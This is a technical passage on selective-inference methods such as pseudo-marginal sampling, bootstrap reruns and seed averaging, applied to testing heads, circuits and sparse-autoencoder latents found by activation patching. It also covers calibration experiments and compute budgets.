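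Statisticians call this kind of method pseudo-marginal sampling. The result of a single run, 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of π(x′), and using it in place of π(x′) still gives the exact target distribution. Averaging several runs per step would also work, but He and Liu cite earlier work in which a single run was nearly optimal for the computation required.

When the selector adds its own noise, drawing fresh noise at every step can make the selection fail even at a good value of x′. The correlated version of the method keeps the noise u from the last success and proposes ρu + √(1 − ρ²) · (new noise), where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the noise also changes only a little. He and Liu use ρ = 0.8 in their experiments.

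Freidling and colleagues apply the same rule to their trials. They redraw the treatments of a few patients at a time and accept the change only if the trial would have continued with the same groups. The resulting intervals had average coverage of 91%, compared with 92% for rejection sampling.

For a confidence interval, the researcher can reuse the draws made under the null hypothesis, weighting each one by φ(x; θ, σ²)/φ(x; 0, σ²). This works because π does not depend on θ. If θ is far from zero, a few draws receive most of the total weight and the result becomes unreliable, so she may need to run another chain.

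### When nearby moves help

Successive values of the chain are close together and often identical, so 1,000 steps contain less information than 1,000 independent draws. Local moves are worthwhile only if they produce enough extra successful runs to make up for this loss.

Suppose selection requires x to fall in a region with probability 0.001 and the selector's own noise to fall in a range with probability 0.5, independently of x. Rejection sampling then succeeds once in 2,000 runs on average. A chain already inside the region can propose other points inside it, so its proposals fail mainly because of the noise. If the probabilities were reversed, nearly all the failures would come from the noise, and local moves in x would not help, though the correlated version could.

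He and Liu prove a more general result. Suppose a region contains nearly all of the distribution after selection, and π is at least ℓ everywhere in it. Let γ be the spectral gap of a sampler that uses the exact value of π and stays in this region. The chain becomes nearly independent of its starting point after about 1/γ steps. To reduce the variance of an average to a fraction v of the variance of a single draw, pseudo-marginal sampling needs at most about 4/(vℓγ) runs, while rejection sampling needs 1/(vC). Local moves therefore help when γ is much larger than C/ℓ, which is roughly the chance that a draw from the ordinary distribution lands in the region.

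With invented values of ℓ = 0.3, γ = 0.01 and C = 0.00004, matching the precision of 100 independent draws takes at most 133,000 runs with the chain and 2.5 million with rejection sampling. If selection were unlikely even near the observed data, ℓ would be close to C and the chain's advantage would disappear.

He and Liu work out the costs exactly in the file-drawer model, a classical description of publication bias in which researchers report only striking results. The estimate T is normal with variance 1, W is independent standard normal noise, and the result appears only if

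√a · T + √(1 − a) · W > b.

The threshold b sets how rare publication is, and a sets how much publication depends on the data rather than on noise. With no true effect, rejection sampling takes about 740 runs per kept draw at b = 3 and 3.5 million at b = 5. The logarithm of the computation it needs grows like b²/2. For pseudo-marginal sampling, the logarithm grows like (1 − a)b²/2, so with a = 0.9 the exponent is a tenth as large. For the correlated version, the computation itself grows no faster than b². Simulations matched these rates.

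If the share of noise, 1 − a, shrinks in proportion to 1/b², the computation the basic sampler needs stays bounded however rare selection becomes. But less noise also means longer intervals. The interval can be up to 1/√(1 − a) times as long as the naive one, by Kivaranovic and Leeb's bound, or up to b times as long when 1 − a = 1/b². The correlated version largely avoids this tradeoff because its computation stays manageable with a fixed amount of noise.

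The file-drawer problem itself does not require a sampler. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, randomly split each p-value into one part for selection and one for testing, and give a formula for the corrected cutoff when selection is a simple threshold on the first part.

### Savings for the lasso and for changepoints

He and Liu then turned to selectors without a usable formula. One was a lasso fitted to 200 observations of 100 predictors, five of which had real effects. The selector first added a little noise to the response, then used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the penalty weight from 32 values. On the dataset they used to compare the samplers, the lasso kept six predictors, only one of which had a real effect.

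The other selector looked for changepoints, the positions where the mean shifts in a sequence of 200 measurements. It repeatedly split the sequence at the best position and used a penalty to choose the number of changepoints, up to four. In the dataset used for the comparison, the true shifts came after measurements 100 and 140, and the selector returned 71, 99 and 140.

| | Cross-validated lasso | Changepoints |
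|---|---|---|
| Effects tested together | 6 | 3 |
| Draws kept by rejection sampling, out of 3 million | 129 | 78 |
| Gain from pseudo-marginal sampling | 67.5 times | 459.5 times |
| Gain from the correlated version | 177.9 times | 594.3 times |

The gains are based on effective sample sizes for the same number of runs, where the effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. In the lasso example, rejection sampling took about 23,000 runs per draw, pseudo-marginal sampling about 340 and the correlated version about 130. The same selection recurred for nearly 30% of the values the basic chain proposed, compared with 0.004% of values from the ordinary distribution.

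These gains are rough estimates because they come from one dataset per selector, and because the basic chain for the lasso was equivalent to only 58 independent draws after 20,000 runs. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of two, local moves still save a great deal of computation here.

### Ignoring a tuning step

Both selectors contain a tuning step, which analysts often leave out when they correct for selection. For each selector, He and Liu measured the consequences of this omission on 200 datasets with no signal, using a joint test of all the selected effects at the 5% level.

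| Method | Cross-validated lasso | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole selector | p-values close to uniform | p-values close to uniform |
| Treat the tuned value as fixed | about 20% false rejections | about 40% false rejections |
| Naive test | about 100% | more than 40% |

In the changepoint case, the error arises because the penalty admits a first changepoint only if it reduces the residual sum of squares by at least 1.25 · log(200) = 6.6. For a single changepoint, this reduction is the square of the standardized difference between the two means, so the difference must be at least 2.57 standard errors. The naive test rejects at 1.96, so it rejects almost every time the selector reports a single changepoint. A test that treats the number of changepoints as fixed corrects for the search over positions, but not for the requirement that the difference reach the penalty's threshold.

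Liu and Panigrahi found the same problem with the lasso in simulations of pure noise, with 100 observations and 20 strongly correlated predictors. The lasso selected at least one predictor in about 270 of 1,000 simulations. They tried three existing corrections that treat the penalty weight as fixed, including the exact method of Lee and colleagues, and all three had coverage below 95%. Multiplying in the learned density for the tuning step restored their coverage. In one example, a coefficient with no real effect lay above the 99th percentile of its distribution when they ignored the tuning, but below the 95th when they accounted for it.

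A researcher can easily make the same mistake in a patching sweep if she tunes the cutoff on the sweep's own prompts and then corrects only for each head having exceeded the final cutoff. That correction leaves out the tuning. Nobody has measured how much this inflates the error for heads, and the inflation may be smaller than in these examples if the cutoff would hardly change from one sample of prompts to another. It is safer to rerun the tuning on every simulated dataset.

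### Power and precision

In He and Liu's experiments, the full correction had much more power than data splitting at every positive signal strength for changepoints, and the same was true for the lasso. This is less impressive than it sounds because of how they split the data. The selector uses the response plus noise W of variance τ², and the test uses the response minus W/τ², which is independent of the selector's input. In the lasso experiment, τ = 0.15, so the test data have a variance of 1 + 1/0.15² ≈ 45, compared with 1 for the original response. That leaves only about 2% of the information for the test, and the changepoint experiment leaves only 1%. An analyst who planned to split the data would reserve much more for the test.

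Liu and Panigrahi added more noise, which left about 9% of the information for the test. For the polynomial coefficients, the intervals from splitting were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the corrected ones. Their corrected spline test had substantially more power than splitting.

He and Liu also tried conditioning on the chosen penalty weight and the signs of the coefficients, in addition to the selected set. This test had similar power when the signal was weak and less when it was strong. It also rejected slightly too often when there was no signal, although conditioning on more should not affect validity. They suggest that the sampler caused the extra rejections. The stricter condition was harder to meet, and the typical chain was equivalent to only 51 independent draws, compared with 102 for the weaker condition.

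Even the main results use short chains. In the lasso experiment on false rejections, a typical chain had 5,000 steps after a warm-up period, equivalent to about 94 independent draws. At a true p-value of 0.05, this gives a standard error of about 0.02, so two runs on the same data could easily produce p-values on opposite sides of the threshold. These errors average out over 200 datasets, but a researcher who reports one p-value would need a chain about 20 times as long to reduce the standard error to 0.005.

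### Selection regions in separate pieces

Local moves can fail when the values that lead to selection form separate regions. In the patching example, ranking heads by the absolute value of their mean effect would select the winner if its pooled mean were at least 0.078 or at most −0.112. These ranges are more than four standard errors apart, so a chain that starts at 0.098 and takes small steps will practically never cross from one to the other.

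If the chain can never leave the piece that contains the observed data, the p-value is still valid, as Freidling and colleagues prove for their sampler. The chain then samples the data given both the selection and that piece, which is another case of over-conditioning. In the example, this would raise the p-value from 0.30 to 0.35. The effect on the confidence interval is larger, because the two-sided region guaranteed a length of at most 0.34, and a chain confined to the upper range gives the same 0.37 as the hard cut.

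If a chain crosses only once or twice, the time it spends in each piece depends mostly on luck, so the p-value can vary a great deal between runs. Starting several chains in different places would reveal the problem, but the observed data give the researcher a starting point in only one piece, and she may not know where the others are.

He and Liu suggest mixing small steps with occasional jumps to other regions. For heads ranked by absolute value, the researcher could sometimes propose −x instead of a value near x. Under the null hypothesis of no effect, x and −x are equally probable, so the proposals remain balanced and the sampler still targets the same distribution. With a less transparent selector, she could occasionally propose a fresh draw from the ordinary distribution. This draw can land in any region, but it succeeds only as often as a draw in rejection sampling.

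## What the methods assume and where neural pipelines break the assumptions

Rerunning a selector gives a valid test only if the data and the selector meet certain conditions. Liu and colleagues prove that their intervals reach nominal coverage as the number of observations n grows, if four assumptions hold.

1. Asymptotic normality: before selection, √n times the error of the estimate approaches a normal distribution.
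2. Bootstrap consistency: √n times the difference between a bootstrap estimate and the observed one approaches the same normal distribution.
3. A smooth selection probability: there is a constant L such that, near the observed summary statistic, a move of length h changes π by at most L · h.
4. An accurate fit: the average error of the fitted π along the line Γx + u shrinks to zero, where the average weights each x by the normal density around the true target.

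If the method averages over a remainder V, as the smooth cut does, normality and bootstrap consistency must also hold for V. Liu and colleagues also treat the covariances that determine Γ as known, though they note that consistent estimates would be enough.

A plain patching sweep violates the smoothness assumption whenever another head comes close to being selected, because π jumps from 0 to 1 at the tie. But the assumption seems stricter than necessary. The estimate varies by about 1/√n, so with a fixed L, π would be almost constant over the relevant values in a large sample, and the naive test would usually need no correction. The error bound in the proof still goes to zero if L grows in proportion to √n, which lets π change by a fixed amount per standard error. A researcher can get such a π by adding noise to the effects before selecting a head. Even without added noise, the jump may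 cause little error. In the drop-the-losers simulation, all 50 groups had the same true mean, so near-ties were common, and the learned intervals still had the right coverage.

Rare selection is probably the greater danger. The proof compares the products φ · π before dividing them by the overall chance of selection, so it seems to hold only if that chance stays well above zero. In the worked example of a patching sweep, the chosen head needed a pooled mean of at least 0.078 to be selected, with the remainder and the rival heads' means held fixed. A head with no true effect would reach that value with probability 0.04, so an average error of 0.01 in the fitted π would be a quarter of the chance of selection.

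### Requirements that all the simulation methods share

He and Liu state three requirements for their sampler, and the other methods that simulate data need much the same. The researcher must know a summary statistic that contains everything the selector uses from the data. Once she holds the remainder fixed, the distribution of the estimate under the null hypothesis must have no unknown parameters. She must also be able to run the selector at any value she simulates.

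A patching sweep that compares mean effects meets these requirements, and the normal approximation provides the null distribution. Greedy pruning and autoencoder training are much harder because they work on the prompts themselves, and no short list of numbers is known to contain everything they use. It is also unclear how to simulate the null hypothesis for them. The model's weights are fixed, so a head's mean effect is zero only for certain populations of prompts, and the researcher would have to draw new prompts from one of those populations.

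The analyst also has to rerun every decision that could have turned out differently, including her own. Liu and colleagues place subjective choices outside the scope of their method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show how much such choices can matter. They searched for circuits in an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, using seven configurations that differed in the gradient approximation, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the values that replaced the original activations. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, the most typical of the seven circuits had an index between 0.09 and 0.57 with the other six.

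If the researcher fixes one configuration in advance, the others do not affect her test. If she tries all seven and keeps the circuit that best reproduces the model's answers, the selector is the whole comparison, which she can rerun. But if she keeps the circuit that makes the most sense to her, no program can repeat the choice.

### Choosing a head by attribution and testing it by patching

Suppose a researcher computes attribution scores for 50 heads on 400 prompts, chooses the head with the highest mean score, and then patches only that head on the same prompts. She selects on one quantity and tests another, so whether the naive test is valid depends on the covariance between the two, which she can estimate.

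Let aₖ be head k's attribution score on a prompt and p the chosen head's patching effect on the same prompt. The summary statistic is the list of 50 mean attribution scores, and the estimate θ̂ is the mean patching effect. Both are means over the same n prompts, so n cancels:

Γₖ = [Cov(aₖ, p) / n] / [Var(p) / n] = Cov(aₖ, p) / Var(p).

This is the slope from regressing head k's attribution scores on the chosen head's patching effects, with one data point per prompt. If the covariance is zero for every head, Γ is zero and Γx + u equals u for every x. The selection probability then doesn't depend on x, so it cancels from the density after selection. This leaves the ordinary normal density, and the naive test needs no correction. If attribution reproduced patching exactly, Γ would be 1 for the chosen head, as in the plain sweep.

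Attribution can be useful even when its covariance with the patching effect across prompts is zero. Suppose a head has a patching effect of 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and an attribution score of 1 on all of them. The mean score matches the mean effect and helps the researcher find the head, but the scores don't show which prompts have the larger effects. A sample that happens to include more high-effect prompts would have a higher mean patching effect but the same mean score, so selecting on the score does not favour such samples.

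For a numerical example, let the winner's mean attribution score be 0.115 and the runner-up's 0.095. The chosen head's mean patching effect is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.05, which gives a naive one-sided p-value of 0.014. Assume that the rivals' scores are uncorrelated with this head's patching effects. If the mean patching effect were x, the head would still have won as long as

0.115 + Γ(x − 0.11) ≥ 0.095, that is, x ≥ 0.11 − 0.02/Γ for positive Γ.

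| Γ for the chosen head | Lowest x at which it still wins | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The researcher does not know Γ and has to estimate it from the same 400 prompts. If attribution scores and patching effects have equal variances, an estimate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.05. The corrected p-value would be 0.020 if Γ were 0.15 and 0.051 if it were 0.25. The theorem's assumption of a known covariance therefore matters here, and she should at least report how the p-value changes over a plausible range of Γ.

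A noisy attribution method does not necessarily have a small Γ. If the score equals the patching effect plus an unrelated error, its covariance with the effect is still Var(p), and Γ is 1. But the error tends to widen the gaps between heads, which lowers the cut and weakens the correction. In GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. Γ cannot be calculated from these figures because it requires both scores on the same prompts. The researcher in the example needs those scores only for the head she patched, and she has them.

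The cancellation also relies on the normal approximation. Suppose the patching effects are symmetric around zero and the attribution score is their square. The covariance is zero, but selection favours samples that contain extreme effects in both directions, so the mean effect varies more than usual. This problem shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but a second problem persists. If the researcher patches the ten heads with the highest attribution scores and reports the largest effect, she has also selected on patching effects, and zero covariance with attribution does not correct for that.

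### Shifting recorded effects instead of prompts

To evaluate π away from the observed estimate θ̂, the researcher needs data with a different mean effect. If she has saved every head's effect on every prompt, she can create such data by changing the saved numbers. For a mean effect of x, she adds x − θ̂ to every effect of the chosen head and Γₖ(x − θ̂) to every effect of each other head k, then reruns the selector on the altered table. If she selected by attribution, she shifts the attribution scores instead. She cannot get the data by editing prompts, because nobody knows which change of wording would raise one head's effect by exactly 0.01, or what it would do to the other heads.

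This works only if the selector uses nothing but the table. Greedy pruning does not qualify because it also uses later measurements from the pruned networks, and a shifted number from the full network is not enough to work out what those measurements would have been.

The shift also changes the mean of the effects without changing their spread, which can be unrealistic. In the earlier example, the head has an effect of 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. Lowering every effect by 0.5 gives values of 1.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation. In a real population with a mean of 0.5, the head would more likely have an effect of 2 on a quarter of the prompts and 0 on the rest, giving a standard deviation of 0.87. With 400 prompts, the t-statistic is 10 for the shifted effects and about 11.5 for the more realistic ones,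 a difference that enters a selector that ranks t-statistics but not one that compares means.

For selectors that need real prompts, one could draw bootstrap samples in which prompts with a small or negative effect appear more often, which lowers the mean effect while keeping every prompt real. The resulting labels can be used to train a classifier, again provided the summary statistic contains everything the selector uses. If the head's effect is positive on every prompt, no such sample can have a mean effect of zero, but few people would doubt the effect in that case.

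### Rare activations and repeated prompts

The normal approximation is riskier for latents than for heads, because many latents are active on only a few prompts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. Latents that reappeared in nearly every run were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens, while those that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18%. If activations were independent from token to token, a 20-token prompt would activate a latent of the first kind about 8% of the time and one of the second kind about 4% of the time.

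Suppose each of 16,384 latents changes the output by 5 on 1% of prompts and has no effect on the others, so each has a true mean effect of 0.05. On average, a latent will be active on 4 of 400 prompts. The expected number of latents active on 12 or more prompts is less than one under the normal approximation, but about 14 under the exact binomial calculation. A search for the largest mean effect will return one of these latents, and a test based on the normal distribution will overstate the evidence that its true mean is above 0.05.

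*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) reports a related failure of the bootstrap when comparing dictionaries. In one synthetic experiment with a known answer, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. In another, where a few rare documents strongly affected the estimates, coverage fell well below 95%. More bootstrap samples would not help, because they can only repeat the rare documents in the original sample.

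Another error is to treat prompts from a shared template as independent, which understates the standard error. Suppose 400 prompts are split evenly among 20 templates, and the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for independent prompts, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large. An estimate that seems to be 2.2 standard errors above zero is actually 1.3 above. Resampling whole templates corrects this, as Suvorikova and colleagues do by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens, but the normal approximation then relies on a sample of 20 templates rather than 400 prompts.

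The bootstrap creates duplicates of its own, which matter if the selector splits the data internally, for example by tuning a cutoff on one half of the prompts and checking it on the other. The halves share no prompts in the original data, but in a bootstrap sample of 400, about 39% of the prompts in the second half also occur in the first. This makes the check too easy to pass, so the selector behaves differently than it did on the original data. The researcher can avoid this by dividing the original prompts first and resampling within each half.

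### How much circuits change under resampling

Méloux and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how circuit selection changes under bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of three language models and three tasks, and reran the full search on each dataset using a gradient approximation to patching. They also tested new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts.

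| Source of variation | Mean Jaccard index between circuits |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Two 20-connection circuits with an index of 0.56 share about 14 connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its index under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

The difference between 0.56 and 0.79 is worrying for methods that rely on the bootstrap. If bootstrap datasets varied in the same way as fresh ones, circuits should change about as much under both. The comparison is imperfect because the averages may cover different tasks (one of the three had no paraphrases) and the fresh datasets may have been larger. But it raises the possibility that the bootstrap is not consistent for a circuit search, even though it is for simple means under mild conditions. In that case, π learned from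 bootstrap labels could be too low or too smooth. A researcher who can easily generate new prompts could check this by comparing how often her selector returns the same result on fresh and on bootstrap datasets of equal size.

The circuit changes because many connections have scores close to the cutoff, where small errors determine which ones stay. Variation between prompts does not by itself explain the instability, since the average over 400 prompts is accurate to within about 5% even if a connection's score has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Some searches also drop connections that no longer lead to the output, so losing one borderline connection can remove a whole path and change π abruptly.

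For some combinations of task and data in GPT-2, the Jaccard indices formed separate clusters, as if the search alternated between several circuits. Méloux and colleagues caution that a few borderline connections could produce the same pattern. In either case, a classifier trained to recognize the observed circuit would have to learn separate regions of the summary statistic.

### Thousands of components and 3,000 training runs

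Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on 3,000 bootstrap datasets. Their theorem assumes that the length of the summary statistic stays fixed as the sample grows. The first layer of their network has 50 × 200 = 10,000 weights with 50 heads, but would have about 3.3 million with 16,384 latents. Even a linear classifier can usually separate 3,000 examples perfectly when each has 16,384 inputs, whatever the labels are. Its outputs for the training datasets would then be close to 0 or 1 and carry little information about π.

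The labels may also be very imbalanced. Suppose a circuit has 20 connections, and each recurs in 90% of 3,000 bootstrap runs, independently of the others. We would expect the whole circuit to recur in about 365 runs, or 12%. If each connection recurred in 75% of runs, we would expect the whole circuit to recur in fewer than 10. Testing one connection at a time avoids this problem, but the number of inputs is still large.

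The number of components hardly matters when the selector runs on recorded effects, because the researcher can shift the table along the line and needs no classifier. When the selector requires real prompts, she can shorten the summary statistic. If only 30 latents ever win in the bootstrap runs, their means probably contain almost everything that decides the winner. The winner's mean and the highest mean among its rivals are enough to determine the winner, but if she kept only those two numbers, subtracting Γθ̂ would no longer leave an independent remainder, because the maximum of many means is not normally distributed.

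### What counts as the same latent

When the researcher retrains an autoencoder on each resampled dataset, latent 812 in the new dictionary has no relation to latent 812 in the old one, so she needs a matching rule to decide whether the selector has returned the same latent.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by its encoder vector and by its decoder vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. The autoencoders had seen the same data in the same order, so the differences came from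 the starting weights alone. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues counted a latent as recurring if the other dictionary contained any latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. In their main experiment, with 16,384 latents, the average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. An older autoencoder design, which penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, had almost no latents that recurred so rarely, but it reconstructed the model's activations less well.

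Some details of the matching rule hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required a one-to-one pairing. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared ways of learning dictionaries for an image model, and ranked them identically by consistency across three seeds whether it matched latents by direction or by the images that activate them. But that ranking depends on averages over many latents, and two rules can agree on average while disagreeing about the one latent under test. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction and activation are logically independent. Even if both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or have perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together.

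*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measures how often latents with similar directions also have similar effects. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings on image models, paired their latents by decoder direction, and removed each latent and its partner separately. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the output was at most 25% of the squared size of the change from removing the original latent.

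| Setting | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Pair passes | Latent passes in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 79% | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the dictionary's decoder directions stayed random. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with high cosines failed, so a researcher who matched by direction would count as successes many reruns that she would reject if she matched by effect.

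The usual cutoff of 0.7 is lenient by this standard. Li shows that the relative squared difference between what two latents add at their own layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The best possible r gives 1 − c²ρ². With c = 0.7, this is at least 0.51 even if the two latents are active in exactly the same places, about twice Li's limit of 0.25.

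The matching rule determines which reruns count as reproducing the observed result, so it affects the p-value. It can also change the hypothesis. If the researcher's claim is about the particular latent she found, the target is the mean effect of that fixed pair of encoder and decoder vectors, and the rule only labels the reruns. If her claim is about the feature that this kind of training tends to find, the target is the average effect of the matching latents across many training runs. She then has to measure the new latent's effect in each run, and changing the rule changes the hypothesis, because it changes which latents are averaged.

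A similarity threshold for "the same latent" also does not divide the possible latents into separate groups, because two latents can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other. The earlier argument that a test is valid on average added up the probabilities of outcomes that cannot occur together, so it does not carry over to overlapping groups. The researcher could avoid the overlap by assigning every latent to the nearest direction in a reference dictionary fixed beforehand. But she would then be testing the effect of the reference direction, and latents near the border between two groups would often change labels.

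She could also test a group of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which rarely recur individually across runs still span similar subspaces. This suggests that training often finds the same region of activation space but divides it into different latents each time. A test of removing the whole subspace would depend less on the seed, but it would no longer support a claim about a single latent.

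### The training seed as external randomization

The training seed is a form of external randomization, and He and Liu's sampler averages over it automatically if every run uses a new seed. π(x) is then the share of seeds for which the selector would return the observed latent when the estimate is x. The p-value compares the analyst's estimate with the estimates from all combinations of data and seed that would have led to the same latent.

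A latent that rarely recurs does not necessarily need a large correction. Let s be the probability that training produces a matching latent and g(x) the probability that this latent wins the search. If s does not depend on the test data, then

π(x) = s · g(x),

and s cancels when we divide by the total chance of selection. A latent that appears for one seed in 20 therefore gets the same p-value as one that appears every time, but finding it again takes 20 times as many reruns. The correction depends only on how π changes with x. When the autoencoder trains on the test sentences themselves, s may also rise with x, because sentences on which a feature has a strong effect may also make it easier to learn. The seed studies do not show how large this dependence is, since they kept the training data fixed.

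The researcher can also keep her original seed for every rerun. The test is still valid because the seed is independent of the data, so she can condition on it. Keeping the seed might also reduce the number of reruns needed. Paulo and Belrose mention that a published collection of autoencoders used one seed throughout, and they suspect this is why other researchers could match latents even between neighbouring layers. However, a bootstrap rerun with a fixed seed changes the training text and keeps the starting weights, which is the opposite of what the seed studies did. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used a seed that set both the starting weights and the training samples, and reported robust results, but it compared only two seeds.

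Averaging over seeds does not turn a claim about one latent into a claim about all dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues' results illustrate how much the two can differ. They used five autoencoders trained on a very small language model to compare how well dictionaries from different seeds agreed on stories about animals and on stories about families. The 95% interval for the difference between the topics ran from 0.023 to 0.030 when they treated the autoencoders as fixed, and from 0.016 to 0.037, nearly three times as wide, when they accounted for variation between seeds.

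Averaging also assumes that the researcher trained with one seed, or chose among several by a rule she can repeat. If she trained ten autoencoders and kept the one with the clearest latent, each rerun also has to train ten and choose among them by the same rule.

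## Accuracy and compute cost on interpretability pipelines

Only an experiment could show how many false rejections these departures from the assumptions would cause. A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that measured the error rate or coverage of the simulation methods on a patching, attribution or autoencoder pipeline. The closest evidence comes from tests of input regions and from confidence intervals for components named in advance.

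Shiraishi and colleagues' test of attention maps comes closest to a simulation method, because it reruns a transformer at many points along a line. They tried it on 1,000 pure-noise images per setting, with images of up to 4,096 pixels and networks of four sizes. Their test kept the false positive rate within 5% in every setting, whereas the naive test and a permutation test both exceeded it. However, the search along the line uses rules of thumb, such as ten times the local slope, in place of the true bound on how fast the attention scores can change. They say it is unclear whether these rules always hold for complex transformers. Smaller steps would be safer but slower. For an observed statistic of 2, their settings cover the range from −12 to 12 in steps of 0.0001 to 0.2, which takes between 120 and 240,000 evaluations of the network.

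The hypotheses concern regions of a single input, as in the exact tests of Miwa and colleagues and Nishino and colleagues, so the error rates do not carry over to heads or latents.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measures components directly and constructs confidence intervals for patching effects that stay valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops at any point. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, 102 pairs of prompts were enough to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average. In a coverage check with 500 runs per configuration, the tighter of two kinds of interval contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, which Asiaee reports as at or above the nominal level throughout. But the guarantee applies to a component or circuit chosen beforehand. Asiaee warns that uncorrected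 intervals are optimistic when a researcher scans many components and reports the best one, and the coverage check does not include that case.

### A calibration test with a known answer

The missing experiment is to run a full selector many times on data for which the selected component's true effect is known, and count how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. The way to obtain such data depends on the pipeline.

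For a sweep that works on recorded effects, the researcher could measure all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on a pool of 100,000 prompts and treat the pool as the population. She subtracts each head's average over the pool from its recorded effects, which makes every head's true mean exactly zero but keeps the skewness of the effects and the correlations between heads realistic. In each repetition, she draws 400 prompts from the pool, selects a head and tests it. Because all the heads have the same true mean, near-ties are common and the test is demanding. To measure power, she can add back part of each head's average.

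Greedy pruning has to run the model, so changing recorded effects is not enough. She could instead add artificial components to the network. Each one adds a fixed number to the logit difference on each prompt, positive on some and negative on others, averaging zero over the pool. Removing an artificial component changes the output, but its mean effect is zero in the full network and in every pruned version. Some will look useful by chance, and she counts how often the test rejects for those the selector keeps. They act only on the output and do not interact with the heads, so this experiment could miss errors that arise from interactions.

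When an autoencoder is trained on the test sentences, its latents do not exist until training ends. After each training run, a researcher could measure the selected latent's mean effect on 40,000 fresh prompts and test the hypothesis that its true mean effect equals this value. The standard error is a tenth of that from 400 prompts, so the measurement is close enough to the true effect for this test.

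She should also run the naive test on the same data. If it too rejects only 5% of the time, selection doesn't inflate the false positive rate in that setting, so the experiment can't show whether the correction works. With 2,000 tests of true null hypotheses, the estimated rejection rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a correct 5% test would usually reject between 4% and 6% of the time. The guarantee holds separately for each selected component, so she should also count rejections for each head. That takes more repetitions, because a head selected in 5% of 2,000 repetitions gets only 100 tests, and its rejection rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

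### What the reruns cost

The cost of a corrected test is roughly

F + R × c,

where F is the cost of the original measurements, R the number of selector runs and c the cost of one run. Each patched measurement takes one forward pass. The activations that patching inserts come from saved runs, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and these runs add very little because all the components share them.

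The budgets below are calculated, not measured. They assume a model with 1,024 heads and 7 billion parameters, 500 prompts of 20 tokens each, and an accelerator that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹ operations per prompt.

A full sweep takes 1,024 × 500 = 512,000 patched forward passes, or about 24 minutes. If the selector uses only the recorded effects, 3,000 bootstrap runs need no further passes. Each run averages a resample of those effects, so all 3,000 take about 1.5 billion additions, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

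If the selector must patch every head again in each run, the same 3,000 runs take 3,000 × 512,000 ≈ 1.5 billion forward passes, or about 50 days. Removing ten heads one at a time takes longer, because the researcher remeasures all the remaining heads in each round. One run then needs (1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1,015) × 500 ≈ 5.1 million passes.

Attribution patching takes far less compute. Its two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt take about as much compute as four forward passes, so 500 prompts take the equivalent of about 2,000. This figure barely depends on the number of components. For 16,384 latents on the same prompts, attribution patching would still take the equivalent of about 2,000 forward passes, compared with 8.2 million for patching the latents one at a time.

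| Selector | Forward passes per run | Extra passes for 3,000 reruns | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep on recorded effects | 512,000, first run only | none | seconds |
| Attribution on new prompts in every run | 2,000 | 6 million | 5 hours |
| Search that patches every head afresh | 512,000 | 1.5 billion | 50 days |
| Pruning in ten rounds | 5.1 million | 15 billion | 16 months |

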